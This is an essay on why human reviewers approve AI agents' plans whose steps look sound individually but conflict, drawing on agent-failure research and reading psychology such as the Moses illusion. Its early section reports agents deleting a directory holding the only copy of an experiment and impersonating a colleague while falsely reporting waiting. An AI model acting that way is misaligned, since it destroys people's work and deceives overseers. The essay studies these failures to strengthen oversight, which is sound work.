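# Why Human Reviewers Miss AI Plans Whose Steps Make Sense but Do Not Fit Together

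## The problem: plans whose steps make sense but do not fit together

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, with little human input. Organisations that use agents often have a human reviewer read the agent's plan, code or result and decide whether to accept it. Reviewers sometimes accept plans that are locally plausible, meaning that each part looks reasonable when read alone, but globally incoherent, meaning that the parts conflict or cannot together reach the stated goal. Psychologists have studied related lapses in readers and observers for decades, and software engineers have studied them in code review. Research on people who check the work of AI agents is much newer.

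Suppose an agent proposes a 20-step plan for moving a company's customer database to a new server. Step 3 takes a full backup on day one. Step 8 sets up a nightly job that deletes any backup more than a day old, to save storage. Step 14 switches customers to the new server on day three. Step 17 restores the backup from step 3 if the switch fails. An engineer who saw any one of these steps alone would probably approve it. But by day three, the nightly job will have deleted the backup that step 17 needs.

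Steps 8 and 17 conflict, but a reviewer needs the dates in steps 3 and 14 to see it. If the switch were on the first day, both steps could stay as written. The conflict is also a silent defect, meaning it causes no failed test, error message or other outward sign. If the switch succeeds, nobody will need the backup, and the plan will look good in hindsight.

Agents have made similar mistakes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists among its representative failures an agent that drops a database backup before the data transfer is complete, leaving no way to recover the data when the migration fails. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running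 experiment. This destroyed weeks of computation, but the benchmark scored the run as solved.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger case. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The paper concludes that the damage "comes from how the steps connect". That is only partly right, because most reviewers would object to the renaming as soon as they saw it. The deleted backup is a better example of steps that make sense individually but do not fit together.

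### Why reading every step is not enough

A reviewer who reads 20 steps one at a time makes 20 judgements. Checking each step against every other takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 comparisons, and a plan of 100 steps needs 4,950. Nobody makes all those comparisons. A sensible engineer compares only the steps that involve the same thing, such as the backups. This works as long as the engineer can tell which steps belong together, but it fails if step 8 is under a heading about costs and calls the backups "old snapshots".

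Checking every pair of steps can still miss a conflict. Suppose the new server has three rules. The team must test the server before loading customer data. It must load the data before the security audit, because the auditors inspect the data as stored. And the audit must come before the test, because nobody may run software on an unaudited machine. The team can obey any two of these rules but not all three, since the test would have to come before itself. A 20-step plan contains 1,140 groups of three steps and more than a million groups of two or more. Most of those groups contain unrelated steps, so the total is only an upper limit on how many a reviewer would need to check.

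### Four kinds of flaw

Flaws in a plan differ in what a reviewer has to compare in order to find them, and different experiments bear on each.

| Flaw | Example in the database plan | What the reviewer must compare | Nearest experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step conflicts with a known fact | A step allows ten minutes for a restore that the reviewer knows takes six hours | One step with memory | The Moses illusion, in which people answer a question without noticing a wrong but related word |
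| Steps conflict with each other | Steps 8 and 17 | Two or more steps, perhaps pages apart | Texts that contradict themselves; code review of defects spread over several places |
| A requirement drops out between versions | The first draft leaves the billing tables alone; the third draft no longer has that rule | The present version with an earlier one | Change blindness, the failure to notice a change between two views |
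| A step is missing | No step tests whether the backup can be restored | The plan with an idea of a complete plan | Expert review with planted errors; checklists |

These categories overlap. The conflict between steps 8 and 17 could equally count as a missing step, because no step exempts the first day's backup from the clean-up.

Most of the experiments in the right-hand column involved no AI. Participants read a sentence, a short text or a manuscript, or looked at a picture or a film, in which the experimenter had planted an error or a change. The reviewer of an agent's plan reads something longer and more technical, may know the system well, and can often run a test or question the agent. The older studies therefore apply to AI oversight by analogy. They can show that competent people miss certain kinds of errors, and under what conditions they miss more of them, but they cannot establish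 how often engineers miss conflicts in migration plans.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Judging a reviewer requires counting false alarms as well as flaws found. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 plans, 10 of which are flawed. The reviewer objects to half of the flawed plans, a hit rate of 50%, and to 10% of the sound ones, a false alarm rate of 10%. That makes 5 hits, 5 misses and 9 false alarms. The reviewer accepts the other 86 plans, 5 of which are flawed. Review has lowered the share of flawed plans from 10% to just under 6%, but 9 of the 14 objections were groundless.

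Two separate things produce these numbers. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells flawed plans from sound ones. The criterion is how much suspicion it takes before the reviewer objects. In the standard model every plan arouses some amount of suspicion, flawed plans arouse more on average, and the reviewer objects whenever the amount passes a threshold. If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both sorts of plan, sensitivity is

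d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations. In the example d′ is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28.

If the same reviewer becomes more suspicious but no more skilled, d′ stays at 1.28, and a hit rate of 80% comes with a false alarm rate of about 33%. The reviewer then stops 8 of the 10 flawed plans and about 30 of the 90 sound ones. Anyone who counted only the hits would mistake this for an improvement in skill. Likewise, when warned readers find more errors in an experiment, we can't tell whether their skill improved unless the experiment also reports how often they objected to sound material.

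Automated reviewers have the same trouble. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading AI models to judge whether agent runs had failed, each tended to err in one direction, either flagging sound runs or passing failed ones. The team then trained a small model for the job and scored it by multiplying its accuracy on correct steps by its accuracy on incorrect steps. Under this rule, a model that called every step correct would score zero on a failed run, whereas averaging the two figures would have given it half the maximum score.

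### Why agents produce such plans

This happens partly because an agent may choose each step by how good it looks at that point. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) argues that step-by-step reasoning selects "locally plausible actions" but does not revise early decisions in light of their later consequences. Step 8 deals well with storage costs and step 17 deals well with a failed switch, but an agent working this way need not check whether the two steps are compatible. In more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 variants and Claude models, Wang, Bai and colleagues found that planning errors and forgotten constraints made up a larger share of failures as tasks grew longer.

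Errors also build up over a run. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) work through the simplest case, in which an agent gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake. The agent then completes n steps without error with probability pⁿ, and its success rate falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes a 20-step task without error 82% of the time, and its success rate falls to 50% at about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the success rate doesn't fall to 50% until about 693 steps, which is why Sinha and colleagues are hopeful about small gains in accuracy.

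Real runs depart from both assumptions, because agents correct some mistakes and their accuracy varies. Sinha and colleagues gave models a plan for keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and found that the models erred more often when their context contained their own earlier errors. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents doing software engineering and computer-use tasks. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, these rates rose to 40.4% and 58.1%. Hard tasks presumably contribute to this gap too, since wrong steps cluster in them whether or not one error leads to the next. In 84.1% of the failed runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

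The damage tends to start early. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated 1,184 failed runs of coding agents on command-line tasks. By step 7, half of the runs had made the decisive error. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which no run recovered, but it took until about step 16 for half to show any outward sign of trouble. The models date from 2025, so the step numbers may differ for newer ones.

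Errors made early in a run are also hard to find afterwards. *TrajAudit* (2026) reports on a tool that searches failed runs for the decisive error. The tool found 19% to 26% of the errors in the first fifth of a run, compared with 54% to 57% of those around the middle. When an error comes near the start, everything after it depends on the same mistake, so there is no visible point where the run goes from right to wrong. A flaw in a plan awaiting approval is the extreme case, because the whole run will depend on it.

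Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the trace (the record of what the agent planned and did) contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on that evidence. These percentages are provisional because an AI model annotated the runs and no humans checked whether they agreed with its labels.

Lost requirements have a more mechanical cause, called compaction. A model can attend to only a limited amount of text, so when a long run nears the limit, the software replaces the history with a summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied a programming test with three rules against cheating: no copying of the original program, no internet access, and no work derived from the original. On average the first summary dropped about one of the three rules, and by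 the tenth about two were missing. The goal and the work done survived because the agent could reread them in its files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In sessions with real users, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that no summarising method it tested kept more than 28.6% of side constraints in coding sessions. A reviewer who sees only the latest plan will find nothing in it to show that a requirement was dropped.

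Another finding concerns how failures vary between attempts at the same task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally ran each task at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, which does not:

Error = Bias² + Variance, and Error-incoherence = Variance / Error.

A value of 0 means that the model fails in the same way every time, and a value of 1 means that its failures have no common direction. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions and software repairs. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the fact that longer tasks are usually harder does not fully explain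 it.

In this study, "incoherence" refers to how errors vary across repeated attempts, not to whether the steps of a single plan fit together. If an agent writes the database plan 30 times and deletes the backup too early every time, its error-incoherence is 0, although every plan is globally incoherent. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post, objected that the technical term departs from the ordinary meaning, but allowed that the paper could honestly have reported its result on task length. A member of the research team replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that they had not studied consistency within a single transcript. The study therefore does not show that longer plans contradict themselves more often. Its narrower lesson for reviewers is that on long tasks, the last failure is a poor guide to the next, so an engineer who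 caught a deleted backup last week may face a quite different fault today.

### Why people still have to approve them

When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control" because the system would ask permission before taking any consequential action. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, treats this as typical of how companies present oversight. The user supplies a goal, the agent turns it into a plan and then turns the plan into actions, and either step can go wrong. Approval gives a person the chance to stop a bad plan before it does harm. It also makes someone answerable for the result, and Passi and Singh warn that users may be blamed for failures they had no practical way to prevent.

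Handing the whole job to another AI model is not yet a good alternative. The best of the six models that Rahman and colleagues tested found the first mistake in 26.8% of flawed software-engineering runs and 32.3% of flawed computer-use runs. A small model they trained did better and may point to a partial remedy. To establish the correct answers, two human annotators independently searched each run for its first mistake. They agreed well on whether there was one and where it was (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.77 and 0.73, respectively). The annotators had a purpose-built interface and a third annotator to settle disputes, but an engineer approving a plan between other tasks has neither.

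Better agents will not necessarily make the reviewer's work easier. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent. Also, as flawed plans become rarer, a larger share of the reviewer's objections are false alarms. If only 1 plan in 100 is flawed, the reviewer who catches 50% of flawed plans and objects to 10% of sound ones will make about 20 groundless objections for every justified one. The reviewer then has good reason to object less often, and will miss more of the remaining flaws as a result.

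## Experiments with one wrong word: the Moses illusion

The simplest flaw in a plan is a step that conflicts with something the reviewer already knows. Since 1981, psychologists have studied how people miss such conflicts, mostly by putting one wrong word into a trivia question. The best-known question is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

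Erickson and Mattson first described the Moses illusion in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). They warned college students that some questions would contain incorrect names and checked that the students knew the correct ones. The students still answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong, according to Speckmann and Unkelbach's review, *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020). There were only four such questions, so the figure is only a rough estimate, but later experiments with dozens of questions have mostly found rates between a quarter and a half.

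Erickson and Mattson next turned the questions into statements, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether each was true or false. The error rate fell to 26.5%. Speckmann and Unkelbach attribute this to the wrong name being in focus at the start of the sentence. Baker and Wagner (1987), in *Evaluating information for truthfulness*, doubt that it was in focus, because people often take the start of a sentence as settled and look for new information at the end. Brédart and Modolo (1988) marked the focus more clearly in a study of French speakers. Their participants wrongly accepted 9.2% of sentences of the form "It was Moses who took two animals", compared with 34.1% of the form "It was two animals that Moses took". Both figures come from a table of two decades of experiments in Büttner's doctoral thesis, *Moses and the Ark* (2002).

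In a third experiment, Erickson and Mattson varied the wrong name. Nobody accepted that Nixon took animals on the ark. So under these conditions, people object to a wrong name if it is different enough from the correct one.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

Politeness probably doesn't explain why people answer questions that contain a wrong name. Reder and Kusbit tested the idea that people notice the error but answer anyway because they can tell what the questioner meant. They tested this and two other ideas in *Locus of the Moses Illusion* (1991), which Kamas, Reder and Ayers summarise in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (1996). Some participants had to ignore wrong names and answer the gist of each question, while others had to reply "can't say" whenever a name was wrong. If people noticed the errors and chose to overlook them, reporting them should have been easier than answering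 the gist, but participants were faster and made fewer errors when they answered the gist.

Speckmann and Unkelbach thought this test depended too much on people remembering and following their instructions. They gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and included "can't say" as an option for every question. The students still chose the expected answer to 49% of the distorted questions. They chose "can't say" for 39% of the distorted questions and 11% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.0, somewhat lower than that of the imaginary reviewer in the previous section. In later experiments, paying participants for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly.

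Two experiments count against a second explanation, that readers never take in the wrong word. Erickson and Mattson had participants read each question aloud, as Büttner notes, and the illusion still occurred. Reder and Kusbit showed questions one word at a time and recorded how long people spent on each word. If people had skipped over the wrong names they failed to notice, they should have spent less time on them, but if anything they spent longer.

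The third possibility is that the right fact doesn't come to mind. Reder and Kusbit had people study the relevant facts, for example that Clark Kent changes into Superman in a phone booth, and later asked them who Clark Kent becomes when he changes in a toll booth. Studying made people faster and better informed, but it hardly helped them notice the wrong word. In Büttner's table, the illusion rate was 31% for studied facts and 35% for the rest, a difference too small to be reliable. An engineer who read the system's documentation this morning may therefore still approve a step that contradicts it.

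### Partial matching

Reder and Kusbit concluded that people compare a question with memory only in part. Kamas and colleagues propose a mechanism for this partial matching:

1. Each word in the question activates a concept in memory, along with its features. "Moses" activates such features as biblical figure, bearded old man and story about water.
2. Activation spreads from these concepts to the facts connected with them. "Animals", "each kind" and "ark" all lead to the story of the ark, and so do many of the features of Moses.
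3. When enough activation has collected at one stored fact, the person accepts it as the match, without checking that every word agrees.
4. The person reads the answer, "two", off the stored fact.

"Nixon" stops the process at the third step. It shares no features with the ark story, and because total activation is limited, any activation that goes to "Nixon" is taken away from the story.

Memory may have to work this loosely. People seldom ask about a fact in the same words they learned it in, and faces and voices change from day to day. Kamas and colleagues cite the Russian psychologist Luria's account of S., a man who made a career of exact recall but had trouble recognising faces because they seemed to him to keep changing. A reviewer who insisted on exact matches would have trouble with every plan that used "customer DB" where the manual uses "customer database".

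Language researchers have a broader version of this idea, called good-enough processing. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, describe it as two analyses that run in parallel, one applying rules of thumb and the other working through the full sentence. The rule-of-thumb analysis often finishes first, and the reader moves on with an interpretation that is good enough for their purpose.

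A missed error can also affect what people remember. In an unpublished experiment that Kamas and colleagues report, participants later gave the wrong name as the answer 13.8% of the time if the earlier question had contained it, and 3.3% if the earlier question had contained no name. If the same happens with server names, an engineer who approves a step with the wrong server becomes a little less likely to catch the error on a second reading.

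### Does it help to draw attention to the word?

Kamas and colleagues tried several ways of making names stand out so that people would be less likely to overlook them. They analysed false alarms as well as hits, which was new in research on the illusion. Their measure of sensitivity, A′, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. Each cell below gives the figure for the comparison condition first.

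| Change | Errors caught | Sound questions rejected | A′ | Reliable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study of the fact with the right name in capitals, instead of the answer | 63% → 75% | 3% → 4% | 0.865 → 0.896 | None on sensitivity; a near-reliable shift in criterion |
| Looking only for errors, without answering | 40% → 62% | 5% → 11% | 0.792 → 0.827 | Criterion |
| Name in capitals in the question | 48% → 62% | 4% → 9% | 0.791 → 0.831 | Both |
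| The same, counting only facts the person knew | 53% → 66% | 4% → 6% | 0.831 → 0.864 | Both |
| A preceding question about what sets the wrong name apart | 47% → 59% | 4% → 3% | 0.792 → 0.836 | Sensitivity |

People who only had to look for errors (second row) caught 50% more of them, but they also rejected twice as many sound questions (third column). Sensitivity (d′) rose only from about 1.4 to about 1.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from a greater readiness to object, though a study with 52 participants could have missed a small real gain in sensitivity.

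Capitals in the question itself raised sensitivity a little, so the paper's subtitle, "Response bias not sensitivity", is slightly too strong. The capitals also raised suspicion, and people still fell for the illusion a quarter of the time when the wrong name was in capitals. Suspicion may also explain part of Brédart and Modolo's large effect. As Kamas and colleagues point out, that experiment had no matching true sentences ("It was Noah who took two animals"), so it could not measure false alarms.

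Other attempts to reduce the illusion have also made people do worse on sound questions. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997) told Dutch participants to be accurate and ignore speed. According to Büttner, the illusion rate was 18.3%, compared with 32.9% when speed counted too, but the careful group also rejected more sound questions. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, hard-to-read type reduced both wrong answers to the Moses question and correct answers to a sound question.

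The last row of the table is the exception. Before the ark question, some participants had to answer "What sea did Moses part?", which brings to mind a fact that is true of Moses but not of Noah. Others answered an unrelated question or named the religions that study the story of Moses, which are the same for Noah. The participants who answered the sea question caught more errors without wrongly rejecting more valid questions. Kamas and colleagues infer that people compare individual features of a word with memory, not the whole word. Printing the name in capitals makes every feature of Moses more prominent, including those that fit the ark story.

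This is a reason not to rely on bold file names in plan review, since bold type might lead engineers to question more of the right files as well as more of the wrong ones. It might be better to put the distinguishing fact next to the name, so that a step that restores `orders-archive` also gives the dates the archive covers. This is an extrapolation from trivia questions, but a team could test it by counting how often engineers miss a wrong file and how often they question a right one.

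### What hides a wrong word

People miss a wrong word more often when its meaning is closer to that of the right one. Van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990) found that people missed 29% of closely related wrong names and 16% of more distant ones. Newly learned links between words can also make people miss more errors. Van Oostendorp and Kok (1990) first had people learn arbitrary pairs that linked the wrong names to ideas in the sentences. In Büttner's table, this raised the share missed from 17% to 32% for distant names and from 30% to 44% for close ones. Engineers learn similar links at work, where they see the names of the test database and the live database side by side every day.

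Similar sound seems to matter too, though researchers disagree about how much. Shafto and MacKay (2000), in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, asked for the line that Louis Armstrong, the jazz musician, spoke on first setting foot on the moon. People missed errors of this kind as often as errors of the Moses kind. They missed even more when a name was similar in both sound and meaning, such as Lyndon Johnson for Andrew Johnson, both of whom became president after an assassination. In Büttner's table, people answered correctly 91% of the time with unrelated names, 70% with names similar in meaning and 51% with names similar in both ways. But Büttner objects that the two Armstrongs share more than a sound, because both were famous Americans and the surname alone fits the moon landing. In Erickson and Mattson's experiment, almost everyone noticed three of the four sound-alike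 names. The dispute hardly matters for file names, because `orders-2024` and `orders-2025` are similar in both sound and meaning.

People can also miss a wrong word because it suits the situation as a whole. In *A Case Study of Anomaly Detection*, Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where the survivors of an air crash should be buried. Everyone knows that survivors are alive, yet in one experiment only 26% to 46% of people noticed the problem, depending on the wording. When the accident was a bicycle crash, 73% to 93% noticed. People expect deaths in an air crash, so burial fits and they pay little attention to the word "survivors". Only 23% objected to another version that referred to the "surviving dead", even though the two contradictory words were next to each other.

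In one of these experiments, detection was 49% when the scenario included extra information relevant to the place of burial, compared with 76% when the extra information was irrelevant. Kamas and colleagues report Barton and Sanford's explanation that people examine individual words less carefully once the context gives them enough to answer. An agent's explanation of a faulty step might have the same effect. A paragraph on why the restore is necessary gives the reviewer good reason to approve a restore without prompting them to check which backup it uses.

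Grammar also affects which errors people notice. Baker and Wagner played 64 recorded sentences to 32 students, who judged whether each was true. Some sentences had a false claim in the main clause. Others had one in a subordinate clause set off by commas, as in "Hieroglyphics, which is usually associated with the Russians", followed by a true statement about picture writing. On average, the students caught 16.0 of 18 false claims in main clauses and 14.6 of 18 in subordinate clauses.

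The gap was wider in written paragraphs, even though the 63 students knew they were looking for false facts and could reread as often as they liked. Adjusted for facts they didn't know, their detection rate was 80% for errors in main clauses and 69% for errors in subordinate clauses. When "and" joined the two clauses, so that neither was subordinate, the rates were 78% and 79%. Afterwards, about nine in ten could pick out what the text had stated, whichever clause it was in. They had read and remembered the false facts, but some had not compared them with what they knew.

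### First answers and second thoughts

Many psychologists have explained the illusion as a failure to deliberate. On this dual-process account, a fast, effortless process produces the answer "two", and only slow deliberation can correct it. If this account is right, the remedy would be to make reviewers slow down.

Beucler and colleagues asked people to answer every question twice. In their first experiment, 100 people had five seconds to choose a first answer while holding a pattern of crosses in memory, which left them little capacity to deliberate. They then saw the question again and could take as long as they liked. They answered 20.4% of distorted questions correctly at first and 35.9% after reflection. On 63% of the distorted questions, they were wrong both times.

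People did not always need to deliberate to answer correctly. When they eventually got a distorted question right, their first answer had already been right about half the time. With a four-second limit and a harder pattern to remember, that share fell to 28%. Beucler and colleagues propose that a correct and an incorrect intuition arise together and the stronger one determines the answer. Their third experiment supports this. It compared two versions of the same distorted questions, one with wrong words close in meaning to the right ones, such as Moses for Noah, and one with more distant words, such as Goliath. Across the whole set, fast answers were correct 13.5% of the time with the close words and 28.9% with the distant ones. With unlimited time, people were correct 30.1% of the time with the close words and still less than half the time (47.2%) with the distant ones.

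People were also less confident when they fell for the illusion. In the first experiment, their confidence averaged 72% for wrong first answers to distorted questions, compared with 90% for correct answers to sound ones. Beucler and colleagues take this as evidence that people sense the error without deliberating. But part of the gap may come from people who don't know the fact in question, since they are likely to be both wrong and unsure. The comparison includes their wrong answers to distorted questions but leaves out their wrong answers to sound ones.

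Other evidence that readers register errors they don't report is mixed. In *Shallow semantic processing of text*, Hannon, Lennertz and Daneman (2007) tracked readers' eyes as they read phrases such as "tranquillizing stimulants", and found some disruption at the anomalies even though readers often failed to report them. The eye-movement and brain-wave experiments in the doctoral thesis *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* found only weak signs that people process anomalies they don't notice. In any case, people's confidence in a wrong answer still averages 72%, so a reviewer can't rely on a feeling of doubt to find the bad steps.

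### A wrong name in a plan step

Suppose step 17 of the database plan restores the backup `customers_0312`, and the reviewer knows that the only complete backup is `customers_0321`. The reviewer may still miss the error, because the names look alike, both refer to backups, and a restore is expected after a failed switch. The step might also mention the file in passing: "After restoring `customers_0312`, which holds all current accounts, the agent will reopen the service." The reviewer will then probably think about reopening the service, because that is the main clause. Reviewers can miss wrong accounts and dates in the same way, as when a plan gives access to `finance-admin` instead of `finance-audit`, or schedules a shutdown for the last Friday of the quarter instead of the month.

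Agents may often make this sort of mistake. An agent that confuses two files will usually confuse files from the same project, so its errors should more often resemble replacing Noah with Moses than replacing him with Nixon. A script can avoid partial matching by checking each file name in the plan exactly against a list of complete backups, but someone has to know that the list is needed.

The rates in these experiments don't carry over to plan review. Participants answered isolated trivia questions within seconds, often with half the questions distorted, and they couldn't look anything up. Engineers review systems they know well, and expertise reduces the illusion (Cantor and Marsh, 2017, *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*). Plans also consist mainly of statements and instructions, and Büttner found fewer illusions with statements than with questions. People in Büttner's research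 also rated typical illusion sentences as noticeably different from samples of real writing. On the other hand, a plan contains many names, and the reviewer has to judge more than whether each one is right.

The largest difference between these experiments and plan review is that most participants already knew the correct fact before they saw the question. A reviewer who needs to notice that step 8 deletes the backup for step 17 has to get both facts from the plan and connect them. Baker and Wagner point out that sentence structure can have a different effect when both facts come from the text. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) put contradictions into neighbouring sentences, and readers missed more of them when the second sentence presented its content as new information than when it referred back to the first with a word such as "this". Referring back prompts readers to look for the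 earlier statement, so they find the conflict.

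## Experiments with texts that contradict themselves

Psychologists have studied how well readers connect two facts they have just read, using short texts in which one statement contradicts another. Each sentence makes sense on its own, and readers need no outside knowledge to find the contradiction. These texts therefore resemble a globally incoherent plan more closely than the materials used in other laboratory work do.

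### Confident readers who miss contradictions

In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) gave 94 psychology students three short texts each, on the Black Death, currency devaluation and politics in the media. The students knew that the texts might contain contradictions, and their task was to find them. An experimenter had already shown them the two contradictions in a practice text. They could read at their own pace and reread freely. After each text, they rated their understanding of it from 1 to 4.

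Each student read three texts, two of which ended with a pair of sentences that contradicted each other. In the text on politics, the second-to-last sentence described frequent swings in voters' preferences. In one version, the last sentence then offered an explanation for "this stability", as if the text had already established it (linguists call this given information). In another version, the last sentence presented stability as a new conclusion (new information). Half of the students read only the paragraph with the contradiction, and the other half read two introductory paragraphs first.

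Students had an illusion of knowing if they missed the contradiction but rated their understanding at 3 or 4. Each row below covers 47 students.

| Length of text | Contradiction phrased as | Missed it | Missed it and felt they understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Given information | 10.6% | 6.4% |
| One paragraph | New information | 31.9% | 14.9% |
| Three paragraphs | Given information | 36.2% | 23.4% |
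| Three paragraphs | New information | 61.7% | 51.1% |

One sentence in the paper's results has the effect of phrasing backwards, but the counts and the discussion agree with this table.

Glenberg and colleagues explain both effects by how readers connect sentences. The words "this stability" prompt readers to go back to the earlier text, whereas they just add a conclusion presented as new to what they have read. Introductory paragraphs make the contradiction harder to notice because they offer more ideas that the last sentence could connect to, most of which do not conflict with it.

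Later work gives some support to the first half of this explanation. Singer, Solar and Spear (2017), in *Validating presupposed versus focused text information*, concluded from four experiments that readers can successfully check given information, although some psychologists had worried that readers would treat it as settled and miss errors in it. In a plan, though, a reference to an earlier step helps only if it points the reviewer to the step with the problem. If step 17 restored "the backup from step 3", the reviewer would probably look at step 3 and find a good backup, when the problem is in step 8.

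Students with longer texts might have missed more contradictions because they were more reluctant to object. Glenberg and colleagues checked this with the consistent version of each text. Students wrongly reported a contradiction in 17% of the one-paragraph versions and 30% of the three-paragraph versions. Longer texts contain more sentences to object to, so it is fairer to compare only the last two sentences, where the rates were 15% and 19%. Combined with the detection rates (79% and 51%, averaged over both phrasings), these rates give a d′ of about 1.8 for one paragraph and 0.9 for three. The extra text therefore roughly halved d′, which measures how well students could tell contradictory endings from consistent ones.

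The illusions were spread among the students about as evenly as chance would predict, so a few careless readers were not responsible for them. Among the students given three paragraphs, 18 had no illusion, 23 had one and 6 had two. If everyone had been equally prone to the illusion, the expected numbers would have been 18.5, 22 and 6.5. With only two contradictory texts per student, this test would miss moderate differences between readers, but the result is evidence against the idea that careful people catch everything.

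The size of the length effect is much less certain, because it varied widely between texts. The introduction slightly reduced the illusion in one of the six contradictory versions and raised its rate by 11 to 63 percentage points in the others. The students in this experiment expected true-false questions. Glenberg and colleagues suspected that an introduction might help readers who expected an essay question, since it could give them a framework for the whole topic. An overview at the top of an agent's plan could therefore help or hinder, depending on what the reviewer wants from the plan.

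The students' ratings of their own understanding were almost useless for telling who had missed a contradiction. Of those who missed one, 68% rated their understanding at 3 or 4, compared with 80% of those who found it. Some of the students who found it presumably felt that they understood the text well because they had seen what was wrong with it. A team that asked its reviewers how well they had understood a plan would likewise learn little about whether they had missed a conflict.

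### When the reader has to draw the conclusion

Glenberg and colleagues had earlier run two pilot studies in which the contradiction was less direct. The text was a 1,600-word introduction to size constancy, the tendency to see an object as the same size whether it is near or far. A late passage contradicted a conclusion that readers could draw from earlier passages, but no two sentences directly contradicted each other. The conflict between steps 8 and 17 is also indirect, because it depends on the dates.

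In the first pilot, 92% of the 24 readers were fairly or very certain that they had understood the contradictory passage. In the second, the researchers tried to make it easier for readers to admit doubt. They told readers that some versions of the text were difficult, asked them to judge each passage in relation to what came before, and interviewed them afterwards. This time 95% were confident, and nobody said in the interview that they had noticed the contradiction without reporting it.

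Many of these readers may have had no chance of finding the contradiction. Only 47% in the second pilot felt sure of the middle passage, and people who have not followed an argument can't tell when a later passage contradicts it. It is unclear why their confidence then doubled at the passage that made no sense.

Glenberg and colleagues propose that readers assume they understand a text until an error signal interrupts them, rather than routinely checking their understanding. An unfamiliar technical term produces such a signal, and so does a failed search for something the text presents as already known. Waiting for signals takes almost no effort, and for familiar kinds of text the assumption is usually right. But if a contradiction produces no signal, the reader remains just as confident. The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994), a review of research on human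 performance, makes a similar point about feelings of understanding in general. People tend to treat them as a direct measure of what they know, when they are often inferences from other cues.

If this is right, an engineer will stop at an unfamiliar command but miss a familiar one that undoes an earlier step. Agents may make this worse, since they can describe a bad step as fluently and conventionally as a good one.

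### Signs that readers do check

Baker and Anderson (1981), in *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, found evidence of more active checking. Their 90 students read history passages on a computer, one sentence at a time, and could go back within a paragraph. The researchers created contradictions by changing a single word. In one paragraph, for example, all industries were privately owned, but in the next sentence the government owned the textile industry.

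The students spent an average of 9.2 seconds on a sentence with a contradictory detail, compared with 6.3 seconds on the same sentence in a consistent passage. They were more likely to go straight back to the sentence before it (16% compared with 6%). When the contradiction concerned the paragraph's main point, 31% went back, compared with 7.5% when the main point was consistent. Baker and Anderson concluded that mature readers evaluate a text for consistency as they read.

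The researchers later told all the students that some passages had contained inconsistencies and showed them the relevant paragraphs again. The students picked out the right sentence in 66% of cases for main points and 62% for details. Only about four in ten both picked it out and remembered noticing the problem on first reading. The students also objected to about a third of the consistent paragraphs. Half of the students had known from the start to look for inconsistencies, but this made no measurable difference to how long they read, how often they went back or how many contradictions they found. Baker and Anderson suggest that everyone was already reading carefully because a test was coming.

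In a smaller follow-up study, 36 students at another university had to explain each objection. They found about as many contradictions as the earlier group but accepted fewer than three in ten of the sound paragraphs. Many objected on the basis of outside knowledge, for instance by doubting that early Islamic society had serfs. The two groups differed in more than their instructions, so the comparison is only rough. Still, a team that requires reviewers to write down what is wrong with a plan should expect some of them to object to good plans.

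Baker and Anderson also asked multiple-choice questions about the passages. When the sentence stating the main point was altered to contradict the rest of the paragraph, 41% of answers agreed with that sentence and 32% agreed with the rest of the paragraph. For another 16%, readers chose the option that the text did not settle the question. Similarly, two engineers could approve the same incoherent plan while believing it does different things.

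### Explaining the conflict away

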